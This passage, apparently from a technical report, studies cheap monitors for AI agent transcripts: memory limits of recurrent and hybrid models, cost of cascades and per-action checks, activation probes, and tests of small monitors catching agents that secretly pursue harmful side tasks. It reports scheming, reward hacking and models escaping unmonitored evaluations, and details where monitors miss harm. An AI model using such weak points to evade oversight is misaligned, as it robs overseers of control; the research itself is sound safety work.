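In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how much a recurrent state holds in practice. They showed small models a list of random key-value pairs, then the keys again, and counted the values the models returned correctly. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With 32,768 tokens, they recalled one for every 36, a small change that fits the logarithm in Koren's law. Models up to 16 times larger with the same state size recalled about as many pairs.

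From this rate they predicted that one layer of a 340-million-parameter language model, with about 130,000 numbers in its state, could hold roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of that size and gave them 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, recalled 3,442 pairs, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. At the same rate, one recurrent layer of Qwen3.8-27B would hold about 22,000 pairs, several times what the supplier list needs, but this figure is extrapolated from layers trained only on recall.

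Ordinary language models fall far short of this. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained several on the same 15 billion tokens of web text and tested how well two of them copied a passage when given the correct previous tokens at each step. On passages of 2,048 tokens, a model with full attention predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet predicted 56%. On passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, the same as when it had not seen the passage. Its state was large enough to do much better, because after fine-tuning on copying, the same model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens and, with further training, 98% at 16,384.

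The likely reason is that this kind of recall rarely helps a model predict web text. Only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample completed a rare two-token phrase that had already appeared in the same context. They therefore repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave extra weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Doing this for the last fifth of training made four recurrent designs an average of 18.5 percentage points more accurate at extracting facts from documents, but slightly worse at general language modelling. A model with Kimi Delta Attention that trained this way from the start reached 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of a full-attention model with standard training.

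A company that builds a monitor usually starts from someone else's pretrained model, so the monitor's recall depends on how that model was trained. The company could add recall training later, but it would need to do so carefully. In the copying experiment, the fine-tuning that taught DeltaNet to copy also cut its accuracy on text without a source from 49.4% to 22.4%. For a monitor, a loss that large would outweigh the benefit of better recall.

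A larger state does not replace this training. Sieberling and colleagues compared 400-million-parameter models on six recall tasks. Gated DeltaNet averaged 26.2% and a Transformer 41.6%, although the two scored about the same on general benchmarks. Quadrupling the state with their proposed method raised the recall score only to 31.1%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. With states of the same size, plain linear attention got 3,743 right and Kimi Delta Attention got 1,988. In many channels, the Kimi layer had not learned to keep its decay factor close to 1, so it kept erasing what it had stored. Most of Kimi K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention. A test of one small layer is weak evidence about such a large model, but such losses would do the most harm over a log of 300,000 tokens.

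Even full attention recalls poorly when the cue doesn't match the document's wording. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed answers inside documents and checked whether models gave the new answer. With an ordinary question, the full-attention model did so 16.4% of the time and the Kimi Delta Attention model 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that precede the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. A payment that repeats a supplier's account number gives the monitor a good cue, but the borrowed credential in the backup run gives a poor one because nothing in step 4 repeats the words "for renewals, ask the infrastructure team".

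### Keeping only what matters

A monitor has one job, so a small memory might be enough for it. The monitor could keep permissions, prohibitions and credentials while dropping thousands of progress messages. Trimmed caches are a good test of this idea because they store some tokens exactly and discard the rest.

Methods that trim a model's KV cache do badly when they have to choose which tokens to keep before the question is available. *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared six such methods on texts of about 8,000 tokens. On a task of finding planted facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.993 with its full cache. SnapKV, a widely used method that keeps the tokens most relevant to the end of the prompt, discarded 90% of the cache and scored 0.077 without the question visible and 0.230 with it. The best method, KeyDiff, scored 0.663. It doesn't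 use the question, because it keeps the tokens whose keys differ most from the average.

The test text was repetitive, and Luo and colleagues found that KeyDiff's lead over the other methods largely disappeared on natural prose. KeyDiff's rule seems well suited to agent logs, where an odd line stands out from repetitive output, but an entry in a list of 300 similar suppliers would not stand out.

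*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) proves that for a certain lookup task, any method that halves the context before the question is given makes large errors on average. The same task is easy if the key that the question will concern is known in advance. Like the counting argument, the proof applies to a task in which every item is equally likely to matter.

A monitor knows the kind of question in advance but not the exact one. *TaskPress* (2026) tests this case by using a description of the task, instead of the question, to decide what to trim from the cache. With three quarters of the cache removed, SnapKV without the question scored 36.0 on one of two sets of questions about documents. Using the task description raised the score to 42.9, or to 45.8 with a second scoring rule. The gain on the other set was only two or three points. A general description such as "look for unauthorised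 payments" should therefore help somewhat, but these results are not strong support for the reply.

Training a model on the kind of question it will be asked helps much more. *State Space Attention* (Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) describes a model that learns which 576 tokens to keep from a longer text. It answered 96.6% of questions correctly in a lookup task on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Three fixed rules that trimmed an ordinary Transformer's cache to the same size without access to the question scored between 5% and 8%. SnapKV, which had access to the question, scored 99.1%. A Gated DeltaNet model trained on the same task scored 99.5%, so a purely recurrent state can also learn to keep what a familiar task requires.

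So developers who know what a monitor should look for could train it on transcripts in which permissions matter much later, and it might learn to keep permissions in memory. But some evidence looks ordinary when it first appears. For example, an account number in a routine invoice matters only if the agent later pays a different account in that supplier's name. Çakar and Pehlevan also note that they did not test tasks in which the relevant information exceeds the memory's capacity, as a long list of suppliers could.

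A model can keep the right text in memory and still fail to use it. Çakar and Pehlevan hid a puzzle at a random position in a long input and asked questions that required several lookups in a row. Their model still had 97% of the puzzle in memory when the question came, but both it and a Transformer with full attention answered no better than chance. Even when the puzzle was short enough to fit in view, Gated DeltaNet stayed at chance on these chained lookups. Writing a summary or a set of notes also requires choosing what to keep.

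### Adding attention back

Most cheap long-context models are hybrids, and there is strong evidence that their few full-attention layers restore the lost recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Waleffe and colleagues in which a small share of attention layers closed much of the gap on tasks that depend on recall. In Zhou's experiments, replacing one layer of a four-layer Mamba with attention raised the number of pairs it recalled from one to seven. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), the best hybrids beat a full-attention model on recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. But hybrids built on RetNet, whose decay is fixed, recalled almost nothing even with attention layers, so the type of recurrent layer still mattered.

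In most hybrid models, the attention layers do nearly all of the retrieval. When Michalak and Abreu switched off attention in three hybrид models (*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, 2025), the models' retrieval scores fell to zero. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) traced how hybrid models solve problems that need two lookups, such as locating a ball when one sentence says it belongs to Alice and another says Alice is in the garden. The monitor in the backup run also needs two lookups, to find whose credential the agent is using and whether the agent may use it there. In the ball example, the recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward to an attention layer, which used it to find "garden". In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the step from "Alice" to the answer on one version of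 the task. In some hybrids, later recurrent layers could also look up facts in their own state, but the effect was modest.

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, measured this division in Qwen3.5-4B, the base of the smaller Gleipnir monitor. They asked questions about documents that averaged 84,000 tokens and restricted how information from the document could reach the question:

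| Route from the document to the question | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of layer | 30.2% | 34.6% |
| Attention only | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Recurrent state only | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The model never trained with one route closed, so the low scores may partly reflect the disruption. The recurrent state still contributes something, because closing that route lowers the score by ten points. It matters more when the model must combine several pieces of evidence than when it can copy the answer from one place, which fits the earlier distinction between running totals and exact details. Fine-tuning improved the use of attention but left the recurrent route as weak as before. Adding a training objective that forced the model to use its recurrent state raised average accuracy by a further 3.9 points.

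Hybrid models rely on a few attention layers for recall, and further training can damage those layers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems. One of them, HypeNet-9B, went from finding 67.2% of planted facts in texts of 256,000 tokens to finding 9.4%. The training had taught the attention layers to look mostly at nearby text. Some of the damage was repaired by restoring the old weights that control where attention looks. The experiments covered models converted from Transformers into hybrids, so models designed as hybrids, such as Qwen3.5, may be less vulnerable. A developer who fine-tunes any hybrid monitor on short transcripts would still do well to test its recall at full length afterwards.

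Sparse attention, which uses less compute than full attention, restores recall only if the model learns to select the right tokens. Zhan and colleagues prove that a recurrent layer followed by an attention layer that picks tokens by content can solve joint recall efficiently, while one with a fixed pattern, such as a sliding window, cannot. But training may not find that solution, and their trained models did not follow the theory closely. Mamba-2 scored 36.6% alone and 70.6% with a sliding window. With the content-based method from the proof it scored only 13.5%, and adding a second selection rule raised this to 74.3%.

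### From recall to judgement

All of these tests give the model a question that identifies what to look up, but a monitor has to work that out itself. At step 4,000 it must realise that the payment needs a permission, look for one, and then check the payment against its account number and limit. A model could score perfectly on random pairs and never make that comparison, while a model that scores poorly could still catch most harmful runs if those runs contain steps that look bad by themselves.

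Recall scores also don't show what kind of mistake a monitor makes when it forgets. A monitor that forgets a prohibition may miss a violation, while one that forgets the list of approved suppliers may miss a fraudulent payment or flag a legitimate one. Because most payments are legitimate, forgetting the list could mainly produce false alarms, which recall tests don't measure.

The precise capacity measurements come from single layers and from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, mostly on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. The Gleipnir monitors are far larger, and the transcripts are about twenty times longer. Real logs also favour the monitor more than random pairs do, because an agent often reopens a file or repeats an instruction in its own words, and each repetition gives the monitor another chance to store it.

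## The arithmetic of cost and coverage

A monitor with an unreliable memory can still catch more harm than a reliable one if it reads far more of the agents' transcripts. Its extra coverage depends on prices, and the usefulness of its alarms depends on how many of them people can review.

### Expected detections

Suppose agents complete $N$ runs, of which $H$ are harmful. A monitor reads a random share $c$ of the runs (its coverage) and flags a share $r$ of the harmful runs it reads (its recall). The expected number of detections is

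$$D = H \times c \times r.$$

At a price $p$ per run, the computing bill is $Ncp$. At a false-positive rate $f$, somebody also has to deal with about $Ncf$ false alarms. A developer with $B$ dollars for computing can afford a coverage of $B/(Np)$, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum,

$$D = \frac{HB}{N} \times \frac{r}{p}.$$

On a tight budget, the best monitor has the most recall per dollar. A monitor that costs 1/200 as much as another and has a tenth of its recall still makes 20 times as many detections per dollar. Once the cheaper monitor reads every run, though, spending more on it brings no further detections, and the rest of the budget is better spent on something else.

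The formula treats coverage as random, which it seldom is. OpenAI, for example, had high coverage of its coding agents but no coverage of the evaluations from which its models escaped. A developer with several kinds of agent activity should calculate $H \times c \times r$ for each kind and add the results, because average coverage can be high even when the activity that causes most of the harm has none.

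### A million short runs

Ferrao and Kumar put the cost of Gleipnir 27B at $0.414 per 1,000 runs, on a rented GPU at $7.99 an hour. They list $94.79 for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The table applies these prices to the earlier example of a million runs, 100 of them harmful. Opus's recall at a 1% false-positive rate is unknown, so its rows give upper limits.

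| Plan | Computing cost | Harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Opus reads every run | $94,790 | At most 100 |
| Opus reads a random sample for $1,000 | $1,000 | About 1 at most |
| Gleipnir reads every run | $414 | 87 |
| Gleipnir reads every run, Opus rereads what it flags | $1,370 | At most 87 |

For $1,000, Opus can read about 1% of the runs. Even if it caught every case in the runs it read, it would have to read 87% of the runs, for about $83,000, to match Gleipnir's 87 detections. Some developers have far more than a million transcripts. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions that an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million. At these prices, reading that many short runs would cost about $200,000 with Gleipnir and $46 million with Opus.

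The last row is a cascade. Gleipnir flags 10,086 runs, and Opus rereads them for $956. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives the general formula for a cheap judge that reads everything and a strong judge that reads a share $e$. As a fraction of what the strong judge would cost on everything, the bill is

$$\frac{p_{\text{cheap}}}{p_{\text{strong}}} + e.$$

In that paper, the cheap judge costs an eighth as much as the strong one, so the total can't fall below 12.5% of the cost of using the strong judge alone. Gleipnir costs 1/229 as much as Opus, so it adds 0.4% of the cost of using Opus alone, and the flagged runs add another 1.0%.

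A cascade catches $H \times r_1 \times r_2$ harmful runs, where $H$ is the total number of harmful runs, $r_1$ is the first monitor's recall, and $r_2$ is the share of the harmful runs passed on that the strong monitor flags. If Gleipnir passes on 87 of 100 harmful runs and Opus flags 80 of those, the cascade catches 80. Opus cannot recover the 13 that Gleipnir missed, which is a small loss only because Gleipnir's recall is 87%. If the first monitor caught 30%, the cascade would miss 70 harmful runs even with a perfect second monitor.

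The runs in this example average about 9,500 tokens, which is short for an agent. The Opus price doesn't include discounts for batches or cached text, and the Gleipnir price is based on a GPU that is never idle. If flagged runs are longer than average, the second reading will cost more than $956.

### What a false alarm costs

Human review is the most expensive part of monitoring. At ten minutes per alarm and an assumed $60 an hour, each alarm costs $10 to review. Reviewing all of Gleipnir's alarms by hand would cost about $101,000, more than having Opus read all million runs. An Opus reading costs 9.5 cents, so using Opus as a second layer to screen alarms before people review them pays for itself if it clears one alarm in a hundred.

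If Opus clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 80 of the harmful runs, about 580 alarms remain, and about one in seven is real. One person can review them in two and a half weeks instead of 42 weeks. A strong monitor might not clear 95%, because the false alarms are harmless runs that one language model has already flagged as suspicious, and another may flag them for the same reasons.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that Anthropic built to catch requests for help with weapons. Rankings of the same conversations were more similar between two language-model classifiers than between a language-model classifier and a different kind of monitor. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, a study of monitors for backdoored code, the best combination of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times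 as much as spending the same compute on a baseline.

Some monitors cannot meet a small review budget at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that if a monitor gives some harmless runs its maximum score, any threshold low enough to flag anything will flag all of those runs. One monitor in the paper gave the maximum score to about a quarter of harmless runs, so it could not keep its false positive rate to 10%. Coarse scores make such ties more likely, which is one reason to prefer a probability to a score out of ten.

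A developer also has to decide which runs to pass to the stronger monitor. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a cascade at fixed computing budgets. They sent the language model the cases the cheap monitor had scored closest to the median, where they considered it least certain, and averaged the two monitors' scores. The combination beat either monitor alone at a range of budgets. But half of their test cases were positive. When one run in 10,000 is harmful, the median run is almost certainly harmless, and even the runs scoring in the top 1% are mostly false alarms. The uncertain cases are then the highest-scoring ones, so the strong monitor should review runs in descending order of score.

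Lowering the threshold soon gets expensive. If Gleipnir sent Opus 20% of harmless runs instead of 1%, the second reading would cost about $19,000. The pAUROC@20 of 0.951 implies a recall of at least 95% at that point, because recall can only rise as the threshold falls. The extra $18,000 would therefore send Opus 8 to 13 more harmful runs, at $1,400 to $2,300 each, compared with $16 each for the first 87.

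### Checking every action

All of these figures are for one reading per run. A monitor that can block actions has to give a score before each one, and it usually needs the earlier steps as context. Pramod and colleagues write the cost of any such monitor as

$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C} \ell(V_t) + \kappa_{\text{out}}\, N_s \sum_{t \in C} \ell(o_t).$$

$C$ is the set of steps at which the monitor checks, $V_t$ is the text it reads at step $t$, and $o_t$ is the text it writes. The function $\ell$ counts tokens, $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token read and written, and $N_s$ is the number of times the monitor scores each step. Some monitors score a step five times and average the scores.

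Take a run of $n$ steps with $m$ tokens each. At step $i$ the monitor reads $im$ tokens, so over the whole run it reads

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{mn(n+1)}{2}.$$

If a monitor rereads the whole transcript after every step, it processes about 125 million tokens over 500 steps of 1,000 tokens each, although the transcript has only half a million. Checking every tenth step would cut this to 13 million, but the agent could take up to nine unchecked actions in a row.

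Prefix caching avoids this repetition by saving the computed state of the text already read, so each check processes only the new tokens. The total falls to $mn$, or half a million. This works because each token in an ordinary language model depends only on the tokens before it, so adding text doesn't change the saved state. The fixed instructions must come at the start of the prompt, because a change there would invalidate the saved state of everything after it.

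Companies that rent a model through an API get only part of the saving, because providers still charge for cached tokens. For the four OpenAI models that Ferrao and Kumar checked, cached tokens cost between a twentieth and a tenth of the normal price. In the 500-step run, about 124.75 million of the 125.25 million tokens come from the cache. At a tenth of the normal price, the run costs as much as 13 million full-price tokens. That is about a tenth of the cost without caching, but still 26 times the cost of reading the transcript once.

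Ferrao and Kumar measured the effect on their own hardware with 96 transcripts that averaged 12,430 tokens. A check before every tool call made 1,882 checks, about 20 per run:

| Cost per 1,000 runs, on-demand GPU | Gleipnir 4B | Gleipnir 27B |
|---|---|---|
| One check per run | $0.13 | $0.54 |
| Every action, no caching | $1.71 | $6.61 |
| Every action, with caching | $0.92 | $1.79 |

Caching made checking every action 3.7 times cheaper for the 27B and 1.9 times cheaper for the 4B. The formula implies a saving of about twelve times, but it counts only tokens, and each check also has fixed overhead, such as handling the request. The 4B takes an average of 21 milliseconds for a cached check and can score a typical whole transcript in 48 milliseconds, so caching can save little time.

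The advantage of caching grows with session length. On an artificial session of about a million tokens and 598 checks, the 4B model took 595 seconds with caching and would have taken an estimated 7,665 seconds without it. At the on-demand rate, the session cost $1.32 with caching, compared with an estimated $17 without it. Caching also changed the scores by about 0.01 on average and hardly changed the ranking of runs, but one of the 4B model's scores moved by 0.55, enough to turn a clear pass into an alarm.

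Some cheap monitors cannot cache at all. Perplexity's pplx-decider, which has the same base model as Gleipnir 27B, lets every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Each new step therefore changes the state of everything before it, and the model has to reprocess the whole transcript. Which of the two models is cheaper depends on how often the developer has the monitor check. For one check per run, pplx-decider is cheaper, at about $0.25 per 1,000 runs. For a check before every action, it costs about $3.00 per 1,000 runs, compared with $1.79 for Gleipnir.

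### Keeping the state of every run

Prefix caching saves computation by using memory. At the cache size worked out earlier for Qwen3.8-27B, the cache for a 300,000-token transcript takes nearly 20 GB. The 183 GB on one B200 would hold at most nine such caches, even if the model took up no space. While an agent waits an hour for a test to finish, the server has to keep the cache in GPU memory, move it to slower memory, or discard it and read the transcript again. Ferrao and Kumar have not built software to manage this across many agents, so their $1.79 applies to one run at a time on one GPU.

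A server can return to an earlier point in an attention cache by dropping the later entries. Hybrid models also have recurrent layers, which overwrite their state with every token, so the server needs a copy of that state saved at the earlier point. *PrefixChain* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts one copy at about 75 MB for Qwen3.8-27B and 222 MB for Kimi K3. In its test with up to 128 coding agents running at once, the best existing system had room for an average of 86 copies, less than one per agent, and recomputed 49.6% of the tokens that caching could have saved. The paper's own system stores mainly the differences between successive states, which makes the copies 31 to 56 times smaller.

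Much of the difficulty with caching comes from agents that branch or edit their own history, for example by deleting old tool outputs to save space. A monitor can avoid this problem by reading the original log, which only grows. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) notes that when each request contains the entire previous one, storing the last state is enough.

Even then, the server may not have a saved state at exactly the right place. The popular serving program vLLM saves recurrent states at fixed intervals, every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B. *FrontierReplay* (2026) reports that the server therefore recomputes 2% to 8% of the reusable tokens on that model. This fits Ferrao and Kumar's every-action test, in which about 8% of the tokens were new but the server processed 12% to 13%.

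### Where the low price comes from

Gleipnir 27B costs 229 times less than Opus 4.6, and its special training accounts for none of that. The list prices for models that read the same test runs show roughly where the saving arises:

| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 short runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with written reasoning | $94.79 |
| Kimi K3, single pass | $25.12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, single pass, through an API | $1.85 |
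| Gleipnir 27B, on an on-demand GPU | $0.41 |
| Gleipnir 27B, on a GPU with a long-term discount | $0.18 |

Using a smaller model reduces the cost most, by a factor of 14. Leaving out the reasoning also reduces it, but the price gap between Opus and Kimi K3 is only a rough guide to how much, because they are different models from different companies.

Ferrao and Kumar measured how much time writing adds by running Qwen3.8-27B on the same GPU with and without a written analysis. The model took 55 seconds to score the 96 transcripts in a single pass and 533 seconds when it wrote an analysis first, although the analysis averaged only 457 tokens. Writing is slower because a GPU can read thousands of tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another.

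That tenfold gap applies to one request at a time. When the GPU handled 64 requests together, the writing monitor processed 16,113 input tokens per second. The single-pass monitor, at its fastest with the same standard software, processed 22,950, only 1.4 times as many. But each written verdict then takes about a minute to arrive, so leaving out reasoning matters much more for a monitor that holds up an agent than for one that reviews finished runs overnight.

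Running the model on a rented GPU instead of paying for an API roughly halves the 27B's cost per token. Low-precision arithmetic halves it again, and removing work that a monitor doesn't need saves another 8%. The lower precision doesn't hurt the 27B, but it reduces the 4B's accuracy to save about five cents per 1,000 runs, a trade few developers should want. The 4B doesn't look like a bargain either. It saves $320 on a million runs, but its recall is 61% at the same false-positive rate, so it misses 26 or 27 more of the 100 harmful runs.

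Idle time can cancel much of the saving. One B200 can process a million short runs in 52 hours, so a company that produces a million runs a month and reviews them afterwards can rent the GPU for just that time and pay $414. If the monitor must always be ready, the company pays for the whole month, about $5,750, and the GPU sits idle 93% of the time. An API at the base model's price would then be cheaper, at $1,850, until traffic reached about three million runs a month.

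Long transcripts also raise the price per token, because attention requires more computation per token as the text grows. The 27B takes 10.8 seconds to read 262,144 tokens, at a cost of 2.4 cents. That is 58 times the cost of an average short run for 28 times the text. A million runs of that length would cost about $24,000 with the 27B and $6,400 with the 4B. At a million tokens, the 27B takes 126 seconds and costs 28 cents per reading. Ferrao and Kumar tested only speed at these lengths, not how well the monitors judge such inputs. For comparison, OpenAI says its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

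### Activation probes

An even cheaper first layer can reuse work that the agent's own model has already done. As a model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant $b$ and turns the sum into a probability:

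$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b),$$

where $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $w$ holds the weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute needed to monitor a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every activation takes $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096$, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The gap in running time is similar. In *MCAIR* (2026), a probe scored an agent's run in less than 0.2 milliseconds once the activations were available, while a language-model judge took one to three seconds.

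At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues first screened all conversations with a small language model that cost a third as much as the second-stage classifier, and passed on about 10%. In units of the second stage's cost, each conversation cost $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. They then replaced the small model with a probe, which added almost no cost and passed on 5.5%, so the total fell to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved far less, because the first stage, which read every conversation, had accounted for 77% of the original cost. The system with the probe refused 0.05% of real traffic.

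Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report a similar result from Google DeepMind. Their cascade checks for requests that might involve cyberattacks. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty on the error rates is large.

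Probes that work on short text can fail badly on long text. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, made by placing an attack request among large amounts of ordinary code:

| How the probe combines its token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
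| Weighted average, weights learned | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores hides a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score keeps the passage visible, but the longer the input, the more likely it is that a harmless token scores high by accident. Using short windows is a reasonable compromise. Training on long inputs also works, but the training costs 22 times as much.

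These tests involve a harmful request that appears in one place, whereas the evidence in the backup run is the link between two steps. A probe might still detect that link, because the agent's activations at step 4 can reflect what it read at step 2. Results on agents are encouraging so far. Goodfire found that probes for reward hacking, in which an agent games the test of its work, caught cases that language models missed when they read the agent's reasoning.

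Probes catch less than good language models when false alarms have to be rare. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best language model caught 55%. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which only the organisation running the model has, so a company that rents its agents through an API has to use a monitor that reads text. Ferrao and Kumar caution that future models' activations may become unreliable evidence.

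### Sampling what nobody flagged

A cascade's output doesn't show which harmful runs the first layer missed, so finding them requires reading runs that layer did not flag. In the million-run example, 13 of the 989,914 unflagged runs are harmful. Opus could read a random 10,000 of the unflagged runs for $948, but the sample would contain an average of 0.13 harmful runs, far too few for this to work as a way to catch harm.

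It is somewhat better as a check on the monitor. If a share $v$ of the runs is harmful and the reader recognises a share $s$ of those, the chance of finding nothing in $k$ runs is $(1-vs)^k$. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) made the same calculation in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* when looking for broken test tasks in agents' transcripts. To rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, they needed about 75 transcripts in which human reviewers who catch 80% of violations found none, or 120 in which an automated scanner that catches half found none.

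Rare harm requires much larger samples. Even if the reader makes no mistakes, finding no harm in 10,000 runs rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Nearly 300 harmful runs could still be among the unflagged ones, so Gleipnir's true recall could be as low as 23%. Confirming that Gleipnir missed no more than 13 would take about 230,000 readings, all of them clean, and cost about $22,000.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes how to get a more precise estimate from the same number of readings. The developer sorts the runs into bands, samples more heavily where errors seem likely, and corrects for the uneven sampling by counting a run picked with a probability of 1 in 50 as 50 runs. For a monitor, the obvious bands are ranges of its score, with most of the readings just below the threshold.

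The worst misses may be runs that the cheap monitor rated completely harmless because it failed to recall the prohibition or misinterpreted it. To catch such runs, *Who Drifted* keeps the sampling rate at or above a fixed minimum and raises it based on evidence from the strong judge, not the cheap monitor. A developer can also plant transcripts with known violations and count how many the monitor flags. Mohl and colleagues made such transcripts to develop their scanners because real runs contained too few clear violations. Planted transcripts give a precise estimate of the monitor's miss rate for a few dollars, but only for the kinds of harm the developer thought to include.

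## Experiments on small monitors judging stronger agents

Researchers also use planted violations to measure what monitors catch. They give an agent an ordinary main task and a harmful side task to do secretly. Then they delete the side-task instructions from the transcript and check whether a monitor rates the run as more suspicious than honest runs.

Sinha, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested small monitors on stronger agents in *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*. They trained nine open-weight models to detect scheming, which means covertly pursuing a harmful goal while appearing to cooperate, and compared them with frontier models. Ferrao and Kumar describe the experiment in detail and reused its data and tests for Gleipnir.

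### Monitors that write out their reasoning

The training set has 8,688 transcripts, mostly of agents writing code or administering computer systems. Half are harmless, and about a quarter are synthetic. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* describes the two methods that produced the synthetic ones. In STRIDE, a language model writes the whole run, including the tool outputs, and revises it using another model's feedback on how realistic it looks. In Gloom, one model plays the agent and another plays the tools.

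The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote four assessments of each transcript, each with observations, arguments for and against the agent's innocence, and a conclusion with a score from 0 to 10. If a score contradicted the transcript's label, Gemini tried again with guidance from the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the assessments, and Sinha and colleagues kept the best one if its grade was above 7 out of 10. The monitors learned to write such assessments. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the Qwen models for scores that were close to the truth and that ranked harmful runs above harmless ones.

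The tests used 6,395 runs from six benchmarks not used in training. Among the trained monitors, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.684 pAUROC@20, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.831, and Kimi K2.6, by far the largest of the nine, scored 0.841. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.802, although it had a written definition of scheming during the test and the trained monitors did not. Training therefore brought a 27-billion-parameter model level with an older frontier model. Newer frontier models did better without this training: GPT-5.4 scored 0.899, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.929, and Claude Opus 4.6 0.942.

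The agents in these tests were often much stronger than the small monitors. Four of the six benchmarks come from ControlArena, an open-source collection of test environments. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* used the same four environments. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each acted as the agent in a third of its runs.

### Hybrid models as monitors

Four of the nine trained monitors are hybrids, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Nemotron. The Nemotron models come closest to a direct test of state-space layers, because they had the same training as two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, which are similar in size but use attention in every layer.

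| Monitor | Type of layers | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | pAUROC@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-30B | Mamba-2, few attention layers | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.578 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Attention | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 0.656 |
| Nemotron-120B | Mamba-2, few attention layers | 120.6 billion | 12.1 billion | 0.780 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Attention | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.718 |

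Judging by their names and sizes, the two hybrids appear to be the models described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and in *Nemotron 3 Super*. Their parameter counts come from those two papers, and the GPT-OSS counts come from *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models.

The smaller hybrid scores 0.078 lower than its attention-only counterpart, and the larger hybrid scores 0.062 higher than its counterpart. The larger hybrid uses more than twice as many parameters per token as GPT-OSS-120B, which could hide a penalty for its Mamba layers. The smaller two models are closer in parameters per token, but NVIDIA and OpenAI trained their models on different data, which could explain the gap. GPT-OSS is also an imperfect baseline for full attention because every other layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

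The Qwen results, unlike the smaller Nemotron's, favor hybrid models. The hybrid Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.684 against 0.628 for Qwen3-8B, which uses full attention throughout, and the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.831 against 0.703 for the full-attention Qwen3-32B. The hybrids belong to a newer generation, though, so better training data could explain their lead.

These scores show no consistent penalty for recurrent layers, but the test runs are all short, and limited memory should matter more in longer runs. NVIDIA (2025) reports that the base version of Nemotron 3 Nano scores 74 on the recall test RULER at 128,000 tokens, 66 at 512,000 and 54 at a million. A fair test of recurrent memory in a monitor would need transcripts of that length and, ideally, two models that differ only in layer type.

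### Learning a probability instead of an assessment

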